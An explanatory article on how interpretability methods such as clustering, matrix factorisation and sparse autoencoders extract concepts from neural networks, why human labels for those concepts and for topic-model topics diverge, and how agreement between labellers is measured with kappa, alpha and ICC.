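# Labelling the concepts extracted from AI models: why people disagree and whether topic models can find a common theme

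## How concepts are extracted from a model and why they have no labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are right, without anyone writing the rules. One family of interpretability methods searches inside a trained network for patterns that recur across inputs, such as internal activity that appears whenever a picture contains a wheel. Researchers call these patterns concepts. Software can find concepts without human help, but only as lists of numbers, so a person or a language model has to describe each one in words, and this description is the concept's label.

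Two people often write different labels for the same concept, and anyone who later reads the explanation usually has only the label to rely on. One proposed remedy is the topic model, a statistical method for finding common themes in collections of text. It may remove the subjectivity or just move it to another step, depending on where the subjective choices occur. The first of these choices occur well before anyone writes a label.

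### Activations and extraction

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. The final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, summarises a sentence in 768 numbers. Each position in the list is called a neuron, and the whole list is a point in a space with 768 axes. A concept is usually a direction in that space, and the further an input's point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is active.

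Put the activations of n inputs in a table A, one row per input. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common extraction methods all solve versions of one problem, which is to find two smaller tables U and V such that

A ≈ U Vᵀ

with as little squared error as possible. Each column of V is one concept's direction. Each row of U records how much of every concept one input contains. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to look like.

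Clustering is the strictest method, since it assigns each input exactly one concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues built the best-known version, ACE, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). They took 50 images of one class, cut each image at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments) to capture textures, parts and whole objects, and ran every segment through an image classifier. They then grouped segments with similar activations and removed the outliers. Each concept is one of these clusters, and the cluster's centre is its direction.

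Factorisation lets one input contain several concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both tables, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to the activations of image crops. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead makes the directions perpendicular and orders them by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) starts with SVD, then re-ranks the directions by how much they affect the model's output.

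No extraction method is best on every measure. In the unifying paper by Fel and colleagues, the SVD-type method had the lowest reconstruction error on ResNet50, a standard image classifier (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering). But its directions also shifted the most when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images (0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering, where lower is steadier). The list of concepts to be labelled therefore depends on whether the researcher cares more about low reconstruction error or stability.

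Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual choice for language models. An SAE is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation list, σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and z holds the strengths of the SAE's features, each of which counts as one extracted concept. The second line uses the few remaining features to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. Some versions add a penalty on active features, while the popular TopK version keeps only the k largest. In their main experiment, the dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The arithmetic is similar to a topic model's, in which each document is a mixture of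 a few topics from a larger set.

All of these methods return directions or clusters, plus a strength for every input. Sorting the inputs by strength gives the concept's activating examples. The methods don't output labels because their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't depend on what a direction is called.

### Methods that start from the label

An older approach works in the opposite order, choosing the label first and then finding a vector for it. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, gives the standard example. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to tell zebras from horses. They collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, run both sets through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular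 to the dividing boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped".

This approach can only test concepts that somebody thought to query. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the number of possible concepts may be unlimited, and that people may choose the wrong ones. Graziani and colleagues call the result experimenter bias, and add that in fields such as biology and chemistry the relevant concepts may be hard to define. Automatic extraction removes the user's expectations from the search, but they can still affect the analysis when someone names the concepts it found.

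### From 400 photographs to ten patches

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues extracted concepts from ResNet50 using 400 photographs per class, for classes such as "tailed frog", from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. They used a general-purpose segmentation model to cut each photograph into segments and kept every segment that covered at least 1% of the image. They passed each segment through ResNet50 with its surroundings masked, then clustered the activations. For each cluster, they computed a small set of directions and scored segments by how strongly they aligned with those directions.

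One of the frog concepts consisted of human hands, presumably because people like to photograph frogs while holding them. In the accompanying user study, participants saw only the ten highest-scoring segments for each concept. They did not see the direction, the weaker examples or the regions that landed in a neighbouring cluster. Participants who found a concept recognisable described it in one or two words.

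Several decisions had shaped those ten patches, and other researchers decide differently:

- The number of clusters. Grobrügge and colleagues used the average number of segments per image; earlier work fixed the number at 10 or 25. Fewer clusters means broader concepts.
- The layer. Ghorbani and colleagues picked one late layer of their classifier as a compromise, because earlier layers group textures and colours better and later ones group objects better.
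- The images. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues collected the images that the model assigned to a class, mistakes included, because a set of correctly classified images could hide the model's biases.
- The examples on display. CRAFT shows the crops with the highest coefficients. ACE's published figures show three randomly chosen members of each cluster. Graziani and colleagues show whole images with everything below the 80th percentile of the concept's activity masked out.

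A labeller who sees only the strongest examples of a concept will probably think the concept is more uniform than it is. Randomly chosen members give some sense of its spread.

The choice of dataset can matter even more. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, while those from a sample of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and bags. A careful labeller could justify any of three labels for this neuron, depending on which collection they saw. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

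A control experiment also casts doubt on labelling concepts from their top examples. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten top sentences for real neurons, and in 82% of the sets for random directions that no extraction method had picked out. They found one in only 14% of the sets of ten sentences drawn at random. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), but the gap between 14% and the other two figures is wide. Sentences that are close together in BERT's activation space tend to have related meanings, so the top sentences for almost any direction seem to share a theme.

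### When one concept is really several

Some concepts respond to several unrelated patterns, so no single label fits them. Researchers call these concepts polysemantic. Graziani and colleagues found a direction for the ImageNet class "police van" that responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to dogs' chests. Another direction responded to babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features must share neurons.

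The remedy was to take the inputs with the highest values along a direction, cluster them, and give each cluster its own direction. This split the van concept into one for the police logo and one for dog fur. The procedure works well in this example, but how finely it splits concepts depends on a distance threshold that the researcher sets. A labeller given the unsplit direction must choose between "vehicle parts", which is true of only some of the examples, and something like "vehicle parts or dogs", which is accurate but explains very little.

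Polysemantic neurons were the main motivation for SAEs. SAEs spread the same activations over many more features in the hope that each will have one meaning, but this approach has a different problem.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE begins training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired up their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The share was 42% for an SAE with 32,000 features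 on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

The 2026 results are more detailed and, for some features, less bleak. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, and estimated each feature's chance of having a close match in another run. The average was about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and just under 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

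Differences in setup probably explain much of the gap between 30% and 75%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), matches between seeds fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features, though the largest SAE also allowed more features to be active at once. Match rates can also be low in small models. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports 21% across three seeds for a model with 14.5 million parameters.

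The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In one configuration, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was close to the reference almost from the start. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well and still contain features that another run would not find. More data does not fully solve this problem. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction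 error.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for at least part of this. Their unstable features cluster in low-dimensional regions of activation space, and these regions reappear from run to run. Each run seems to divide the same region into features differently. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 known features in a shared two-dimensional plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

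These are differences between concepts, which are easy to confuse with differences between labels. Two examples from Paulo and Belrose show the distinction. One pair of features from different seeds had an alignment of 0.97. The first was labelled as adverbs that "express" frequency and the second as adverbs "indicating" frequency, which is practically the same concept in slightly different wording. Another pair had an alignment of 0.10. One label was about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the other about characters embedded in longer words, because the concepts themselves were different. With BERT's neuron 221, the concept stays the same but the evidence changes. A fair test of disagreement between labellers therefore has to hold both the direction and the examples constant.

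A convincing label also doesn't show that a concept is reproducible. The Supreme Court feature had no counterpart in the other run, yet its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but labels written by a language model could still score well.

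### What people do with the labels

The most direct use of labels is in reading an explanation. CRAFT's best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 classified as "shovel". Fel and colleagues traced the decision mainly to two concepts, which they labelled "dirt" and "ski pants". These labels readily suggest an explanation, that people in ski pants shovel snow. If someone had labelled the second concept "padded white fabric", the explanation would have been much vaguer, even though the image crops and the underlying numbers would have been the same.

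Labels also help people check whether a model relies on the wrong features. The hands in the frog class may be one example. Ghorbani and colleagues found another possible example using ACE. The most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. They could do this because the label named something a person could count. They describe the captions in their figures as "our subjective interpretation of the extracted concept".

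Researchers also rely on labels to choose which SAE features to study. Nobody will read the activating examples of 131,000 features, so a researcher looking for features related to deception, for example, will search the labels first. That search may miss features with vague or mistaken labels.

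## How people choose a label and why they choose differently

To label a concept, a person looks over the examples that activate it, notices some before others and guesses what they have in common. They adjust the guess until it fits most of the remaining examples, then decide how specific to be and pick a word. Two careful people can disagree at any of these steps, sometimes only about wording and sometimes about what the model has learned.

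The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from people labelling topics rather than concepts. A topic model produces lists of words that tend to occur together, and each list, or topic, needs a label. Labelling a topic resembles labelling a concept because in both cases the labeller gets a ranked set of examples and no name. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to label topics and write down their reasons.

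The researchers ran the same topic model on three collections: research papers in computational linguistics, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and questions about software design from the programming site Stack Overflow. They picked five topics from each. Twelve people with some background in language technology labelled the research topics, 14 people in the US labelled the Senate topics, and 10 people familiar with software design labelled the programming topics. Participants saw a topic's 25 most probable words in a column, with the most probable at the top. They wrote a short label, scored ten statements about the topic (such as "This topic is easy to label") from 0 to 100, and explained their answers.

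The study collected 180 labels with rationales. Hingmire alone sorted the rationales into themes, so the study's account of how people interpret topics reflects one person's reading of those rationales.

### What people notice first

Two participants saw the same 25 words for a Senate topic, in the same order, and labelled it differently. The list began with "freedom", "religious" and "american", and also included "cuba" (15th), "war" (17th) and "cuban" (25th). One participant chose "Religious Freedom in American Government" because "religious" and "freedom" were the top two words, and wasn't sure that the Cuban words belonged. The other chose "Spanish-American War", pointing to Cuba, America, war and freedom, and found the religious words confusing.

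Hingmire and colleagues explain this with anchoring and adjustment, an idea that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who are unsure of an answer start from whatever comes to mind and adjust from there. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington left the presidency might start from 1776, the year of independence, and add some years. People often stop adjusting too early, so their answer stays close to the starting point. When people label a topic, their anchor is a few words that stand out to them, and these words differ from person to person.

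Which words stand out to a person depends partly on what they know. The word list for one research topic began with "dependency", "parsing" and "parser", terms from the analysis of sentence structure. Three participants labelled the topic "dependency parsing". Another participant, unsure what the topic was, thought "tree" and "dependency" hinted at a data structure and wrote "data". A fifth, also unfamiliar with the topic, chose "parser" because they had used one. All 12 participants had some background in the field, so the general public would probably have chosen more varied labels.

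Expertise doesn't always make people's labels more similar, though. For a topic about threads and locks, which programs use to share resources safely, two participants chose different labels that a programmer could defend. One wrote "Operating Systems", naming it after a university course that had covered the subject. The other wrote a label about databases and transaction processing, because words such as "lock" and "transaction" suggested it.

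Word order may also affect the choice of label. A topic on logic opened with "logical" and "entailment", and one participant labelled it "Logical entailment". They said they might have chosen natural language inference (the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another) if its abbreviation had been at the top of the list instead of 21st. Another participant thought the order made little difference. The only evidence in the study is participants' own accounts, because everyone saw the words in the same order. Shuffling the list for half of the participants would have been a better test.

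Recent events also affected the labels. The researchers had told all participants that the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017, but the study took place in spring 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For a topic on foreign relations that included "russia" and "ukraine", one participant wrote "Ukraine and Russian Conflict". This label may be right even if the participant was thinking of the 2022 invasion, because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Another wrote "Assistance", explaining that the US had been assisting Ukraine since the war began. A third remembered the dates and guessed that the topic was about Ukraine's efforts to join NATO.

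The labeller's task has a similar effect, as evidence from image concepts shows. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Müller (2025) asked 33 people to judge an AI system that supposedly classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. The system wasn't real, and Müller put together all the images by hand. Each decision came with a concept, shown as five image snippets, and participants used a word or short phrase to describe what the system had seen. The five types of concept matched the classified photograph to different degrees. The table illustrates them with a photograph of someone walking on the tracks. Its last three columns give the share of labels, across all the scenes, that mentioned each kind of information.

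| Concept type | What the five snippets show | Relation to tracks | Action | Surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 94% | 56% | under 1% |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing different things | 94% | 37% | 0% |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 96% | 35% | under 1% |
| Wrong relation | People walking, in varying positions relative to tracks | 87% | 37% | under 1% |
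| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, with no tracks | 12% | 31% | 42% |

The last row is the most interesting for anyone who wants to use labels to find a model's mistakes. Its five snippets had only clothing or a similar surface feature in common, yet fewer than half of the labels mentioned it. Some people just wrote "person" or "man". In the "wrong relation" row, the only important thing the snippets shared was an action, but only 37% of labels named an action, while 87% named a relation to the tracks. Müller coded whether a label contained a relation, not whether it fitted the snippets, so some of these may have been broad phrases like "near the tracks". Still, participants seem to have described what matters for railway safety more readily than what the snippets shared.

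If a real model had learned to associate danger with blue jeans, many of these labels would have hidden the problem. Participants did notice that something was wrong. They gave the system an average of 32 points out of 100 when its concepts were irrelevant and 63 when they were precise, but someone who read only the labels would not have known the reason for the low scores.

### Adjusting the guess

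Once people have a theme in mind, they fit the remaining examples to it. A Senate topic about equal rights contained the word "black" alongside "women", "voting" and "pay". One participant treated "black" as one of several categories of people and labelled the topic "American Human Rights". Another took it as part of the same struggle and wrote "Women's rights". A third wrote "Equal Rights" and explained the topic as a movement for equality between women and men, without mentioning "black".

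People also fill gaps from memory. One participant thought of NATO even though "nato" was not on the list. This can be a sign of expertise. Hingmire and colleagues give an example in which David Hall, Daniel Jurafsky and Christopher Manning labelled a topic "Categorial Grammar" although neither word was among the top words shown. The list did include "lambek", the name of a mathematician whose work is central to that field. A specialist would recognise the topic from that name, but it would not help anyone else.

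The same habit can lead people to stereotypes. One topic combined the Zika virus, Ebola, abortion and Planned Parenthood (an American provider of reproductive health care). One participant took the diseases and abortion as signs of African problems and labelled the topic "African Aid". Others labelled it "Abortion and birth control" or "Health Emergencies". Another tried to fit nearly everything in with "Public funding for women's reproductive health related to the Zika virus".

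Hingmire and colleagues also sketch a mathematical version of this process. Let E stand for a person's circumstances, including their memories, experience and purpose. The person first picks out a set of salient words, a, then arrives at a first interpretation, m, and then considers a revised interpretation, m*, in light of some other word, w:

a ~ P_S(a | E)

m ~ P_U(m | a, E)

m* ~ P_U(m* | m, w, a, E)

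The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". P_S describes which words tend to stand out to this person, and P_U describes which interpretations seem likely to them. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method, accepts or rejects each revision, and the process repeats until the interpretation settles.

This framework is still a proposal. The researchers have not estimated either distribution for a real person, and they say the framework needs rigorous testing. It does help separate two sources of disagreement. Two people may share the same background knowledge but notice different words, in which case showing each of them the other's anchor might help them agree. Or they may notice the same words but associate them with different things, in which case more discussion of the word list probably won't help. The model also leaves unclear why a first guess would have lasting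 effects, because the starting point of this kind of algorithm stops mattering if it runs for long enough. Either people would have to stop early, or the salient words would have to keep influencing every later step.

### How specific to be

Two people who agree on the theme can still describe it at different levels. For a research topic whose first words were "bert", "fine" and "transformer", the 12 labels included "BERT", "Large language models", "language model" and "Natural Language Processing", all of which are true of the topic. One of the participants who wrote "BERT" pointed out that the list did not mention GPT or other models. Another saw the words as typical of large language models in general. For almost all of the 15 topics, participants also varied widely in how strongly they agreed that the topic could be divided into subtopics.

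In the railway experiment, almost everyone mentioned the relation to the tracks, except when labelling irrelevant concepts. Some people almost never mentioned actions, while others often did. The request for a word or short phrase may have encouraged people to leave actions out, as Müller acknowledges. Expertise may also matter, since the participants were novices, whereas train drivers habitually look at what people are doing and where their attention is. Müller also cites research showing that speakers of different languages differ in how readily they mention the manner of a movement, such as strolling or running. All of the railway labels came from fluent German speakers.

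A general label can leave out information that a reader needs. "Person on tracks" is correct whether the snippets show people walking on the tracks, people standing on them, or a mixture, so a reader who has only the label can't tell whether the model distinguishes between walking and standing. "Person walking on tracks" would exclude the other two cases, but if the labeller has looked at only five snippets, the walking may be a coincidence.

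Participants did not see much value in generality either. They rated a generalising concept lower than a precise one (55 against 63), and about the same as a concept that consistently showed the wrong action (57). Müller had expected them to rate the generalising concept as highly as the precise one, since an AI system should be able to ignore unimportant details. In their explanations, participants often criticised concepts for being too varied or imprecise, and none complained that a concept was too precise.

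### Picking the word

People who agree on the theme and the level of detail still have to choose a word. For *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues collected the words that people spontaneously used for objects in five application-related domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. *Information Retrieval*, a later chapter that describes the result as its own group's finding, gives a range of 10–20%, depending on the task.

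The arithmetic behind such a figure is simple. If a share p₁ of people use the first word for something, p₂ use the second word, and so on, the chance that two people match is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose that 35% of people use the most popular word and the other 65% are spread evenly over 13 alternatives. Two people will then match about 15% of the time. If the sum of the squared shares is below 0.20, the square of the largest share must also be below 0.20, so the most popular word has a share below 45%. On average, then, most people would not have chosen even the best possible one-word label. According to Furnas and colleagues, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80–90% of the time in many common situations.

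These figures are a useful but rough baseline for concept labels. Two labellers who write different words may have seen the same thing, so we should expect few identical labels even when nobody disagrees about the content. Exact matches are probably rarer for concepts than for familiar objects, because a pattern in ten image patches is harder to name and concept labels are often phrases.

Different words for the same thing still make features harder to find, since a search for "deception" could miss a feature labelled "lying". *Information Retrieval* reports that searches in controlled tests routinely missed 50–80% of the known relevant material, and gives varied wording as one reason. Search tools that compare meanings instead of exact words should reduce the problem, but they can't recover a detail that the labeller left out.

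### Synonyms, levels of generality and incompatible readings

A simple way to classify two different labels is to ask which new inputs each labeller expects to activate the concept or, for a topic, which new documents each expects to belong to it.

If the expectations are the same, the labels are synonyms. A clear example is the software topic that one participant labelled "OOP" and another labelled "Object-oriented programming".

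One label is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. A paper about BERT fits both "BERT" and "language model", but a paper about GPT fits only "language model". Both labels can be true of the examples the labellers saw. The labellers disagree about a fact only if each means their label to cover exactly what belongs to the concept, which people writing two-word labels rarely do.

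If the expectations conflict, the readings are incompatible. For example, a speech about prayer in schools would support the label "Religious Freedom in American Government" and count against "Spanish-American War". Of these differences, only this one is a dispute about what the topic, or the model, represents.

Real labels don't always fit the classification neatly. For example, "Operating Systems" and a label about database transactions overlap, but neither contains the other. Still, the classification does show that a topic can have many different labels whether or not people agree on its theme. A topic about tweets, users and comments received 12 labels. Eleven of them named social media or Twitter in some form, though they differed a good deal in wording and generality, and the only real outlier was "zombie". Of the 14 labels for the freedom topic, seven were about freedom and religion,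 including one about freedom and religion in Cuba. The other seven included "The cuban missile crisis in America", "Talk about Cuban lifting embargo", "American Greatness" and "Random".

The reliability figures that Hingmire and colleagues report measure how consistently participants rated topic quality, not how they labelled the topics. Participants scored ten statements about each topic, and the researchers used these scores to calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC), which runs from about 0 for no consistency to 1 for perfect consistency. The values ranged from 0.45 for the freedom topic to 0.96 for a topic on student loans, and were poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics. Each value is the reliability of an average over 10 to 14 people, which is higher than the reliability of one person's ratings. By the standard conversion formula, 0.45 for the average of 14 people corresponds to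 about 0.06 for a single person.

Agreement on ratings matches agreement on labels at the extremes. The freedom topic had the least consistent ratings and very scattered labels, while 13 of the 14 labels for the student-loan topic were about student loans or financial aid. Between the extremes, the two kinds of agreement can differ. The social-media topic had a rating reliability (ICC) of only 0.54 despite its nearly unanimous labels, while the BERT topic reached 0.91 with labels at several levels of generality. Ranking these two topics by ICC would therefore reverse their order on label agreement.

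### Do different labels make a topic less interpretable?

Hingmire and colleagues argue that two people can both find a topic interpretable and still label it differently. They define a topic as interpretable to a person who can build a scenario that explains how its words are likely to be related, and two people can build different scenarios. They reject the assumption, sometimes made by researchers who evaluate topic models, that people will agree on the label of an interpretable topic, and attribute it to Fred Morstatter and Huan Liu, and to Caitlin Doogan and Wray Buntine. In their example, how a reader interprets a topic with the words "logic", "quantum", "formal" and "automata" depends on how much the reader knows about formal semantics and quantum physics. They also cite a study of software projects in which developers and managers interpreted topics differently, and found those relevant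 to their own work easier to interpret.

The argument is clearly right for synonyms. It also works for labels that differ in generality, though a broad label may be too vague for some purposes. If one person writes "BERT" and another writes "language model", that doesn't mean the BERT topic is hard to understand.

It is much weaker for incompatible readings. The participant who wrote "Spanish-American War" built a scenario, so the topic was interpretable to them under this definition. But that war took place in 1898, and a person could check whether a set of Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017 was about it by reading them. If the definition depends on whether someone can form an interpretation, a mistaken interpretation counts as much as a correct one.

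The participants' own scores also suggest that agreement and interpretability are not completely separate. Across the 15 topics, average scores for "Others will have similar interpretations" correlated positively with all three measures of interpretability (0.57, 0.61 and 0.72) and negatively with how much people felt they needed to see the relevant documents (−0.90). The sample is small, and the scores measure expected rather than actual agreement, but they suggest that people expect disagreement mainly when they have too little information. The two participants with opposing readings of the freedom topic both wrote that they would need to see documents, and the study did not show them any. Some apparent differences in perspective may be guesses based on too little evidence, and better evidence could reduce them.

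How much disagreement is acceptable also depends on the purpose. Hingmire and colleagues suggest that consistency may be necessary when analysing laws or healthcare documents, while a variety of readings can be useful for poetry. Labelling a concept inside a neural network seems closer to analysing laws. The concept's activity on any given input is a number that is the same for every observer, so people can test conflicting labels by comparing the activity each one predicts with the actual activity.

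Polysemantic concepts are an exception, because incompatible labels may each be right about part of the concept, as with the BERT neuron whose top sentences had a different theme in each dataset. Voting between the labels would then discard correct information, and the disagreement can be the first sign that the concept needs splitting.

A study's conclusion can also depend on its labels more than the researchers realise. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning labelled one topic "Classical MT" and another "Statistical MT" (MT is machine translation) and used them to argue that the field had gone through a paradigm shift. Hingmire and colleagues object that the three researchers did not explain how they chose the labels, which leaves the conclusion open to challenge. In Naoki Egami and colleagues' study of attitudes to immigration, two topics shared five of their top ten words. The researchers labelled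 one as jail followed by deportation and the other as "No prison, deportation", even though "prison" was the second most probable word in the latter. They chose these labels after careful validation and discussion, but a reader with only the word lists could easily have swapped them and so reversed the result.

For cases like these, Hingmire and colleagues propose a "Topic Card", a short record of who labelled a topic, their background and purpose, the reasons for each label, and how much a different interpretation would change the results. The last item is probably the most useful, because a different label doesn't always affect the findings. Most analyses would be the same if "social media" were relabelled "Twitter", but replacing "No prison, deportation" with "Prison, then deportation" would change what the respondents appear to believe.

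## Measuring agreement, and what disagreement does to an evaluation

To find out whether a topic model or any other remedy makes labellers agree more, researchers need a way to measure agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. It can mislead because people sometimes agree by chance, and because someone has to decide which free-text labels count as the same answer. Both problems also affect evaluation, where a concept's score depends on the label someone chose for it and on the people who judged that label.

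### Correcting for chance

In an invented example, two raters judge whether each of 20 labels is acceptable. They both accept 17, both reject 1, and split over the other 2, each rejecting one that the other accepts. They agree on 18 of the 20 labels, so raw agreement is 90%.

Each rater accepted 18 labels, or 90%. If they had accepted 90% of labels at random, without reading them, they would both have accepted a label 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Luck alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining gap the raters closed. With Pₒ for observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

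κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If the raters had instead both accepted 9 labels, both rejected 9 and disagreed on 2, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, although some people find it annoying that equally careful raters get a lower kappa when most of the labels are good. The raters in the first example rejected three labels between them, but agreed on only one of the three. If the goal is to find bad labels, the 90% figure makes their agreement look better than it was.

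Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can treat a near miss as better than a large one:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool, regardless of item. For yes-or-no answers, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. For numerical scores, researchers can use the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts much less than 1 against 5. In the invented example, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.185, which gives an alpha of 0.46, very close to kappa. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) suggests kappa when two fixed but distinct groups of raters judge every item, and alpha when the raters are interchangeable and use an ordered scale.

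For scores, another common measure is the ICC, which Hingmire and colleagues used for their topic ratings. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines it as the variance between subjects divided by the total variance. The subjects here are the labels or explanations that people rate. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which measures how far judges agree when they grade answers, gives the formula for the version known as ICC(2,1). With n items and k raters,

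ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_C − MS_E)]

The three mean squares come from a standard analysis of variance. MS_R reflects how much the items' average scores differ, MS_C how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_E whatever variation is left. The formula is easier to read in terms of the variances it estimates:

ICC(2,1) = σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rater + σ²_residual)

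The rater term is large when some people are consistently stricter than others. The residual term covers everything else, including disagreements about particular items.

Suppose one rater scores three labels 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the labels identically, but ICC(2,1) is 0.67 because the second rater is always a point stricter. The consistency version of ICC ignores such offsets and would give 1. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* uses ICC(2,1) because a benchmark needs judges to assign the same score. Someone who only wants to know which labels are better could reasonably use the consistency version.

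Researchers often use rules of thumb to interpret agreement statistics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor, 0.40–0.59 as fair, 0.60–0.74 as good and anything higher as excellent, and doesn't rely on data with an alpha below 0.67. These cut-offs are conventions, and they don't show why a value is low.

### When two free-text labels count as the same

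A researcher who collects free-text labels needs a rule for deciding which labels match before using any of these formulas. Two people who both tick "acceptable" have clearly given the same answer, but two people who write "wheel" and "tyre" may or may not have.

Suppose five people label one concept "wheel", "wheel", "tyre", "car wheel" and "round thing". Agreement is the share of the ten pairs of labels that match, so it depends on what the researcher counts as a match. If only identical labels match, there is one matching pair and agreement is 0.1. If the researcher merges "wheel", "tyre" and "car wheel" as near-synonyms, six pairs match and agreement is 0.6. If a broader term also matches a narrower one, "round thing" matches all the other labels and agreement is 1.0.

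These rules correspond to the kinds of difference between labels described earlier. Exact matching counts synonyms, differences in generality and incompatible readings as disagreement. Merging synonyms leaves only the last two, and accepting broader terms as well leaves only incompatible readings. The boundaries are a matter of judgement. For example, "car wheel" is narrower than "wheel", and a researcher who did not merge them would report 0.3.

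Stanik, Pietz and Maalej (2021), in *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments*, wrote down their matching rules. They clustered 138,639 English tweets about a telecommunications company and found 425 topics, which covered 23% of the tweets. For 100 of these topics, two annotators independently read ten random tweets and described what triggered the tweets, what concerned the users, which entity they addressed (such as a company or a device) and what emotion they expressed. The annotators chose the emotion from a five-point scale and wrote the other answers in their own words.

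The researchers then compared the two descriptions of each topic under four rules:

- Differences in wording don't matter. "Network status inquiry" matches "Details about network problem".
- If one annotator fills in an attribute and the other says the topic has none, they disagree, because a blank implies a broader topic.
- Different levels of abstraction are a disagreement. "Contract" does not match "Payment", since tweets about contracts could also concern changes to the terms.
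- The same idea under a different heading is still an agreement. For a topic about a phone raffle, one annotator entered the phone's hashtag as the trigger and the other entered the phone as an entity.

Under these rules the annotators agreed 91% of the time. Agreement was 97% for triggers and entities, 87% for concerns and 84% for emotions. Emotion was the only attribute with a fixed list of answers, so it was the only one where the matching rule didn't allow small differences.

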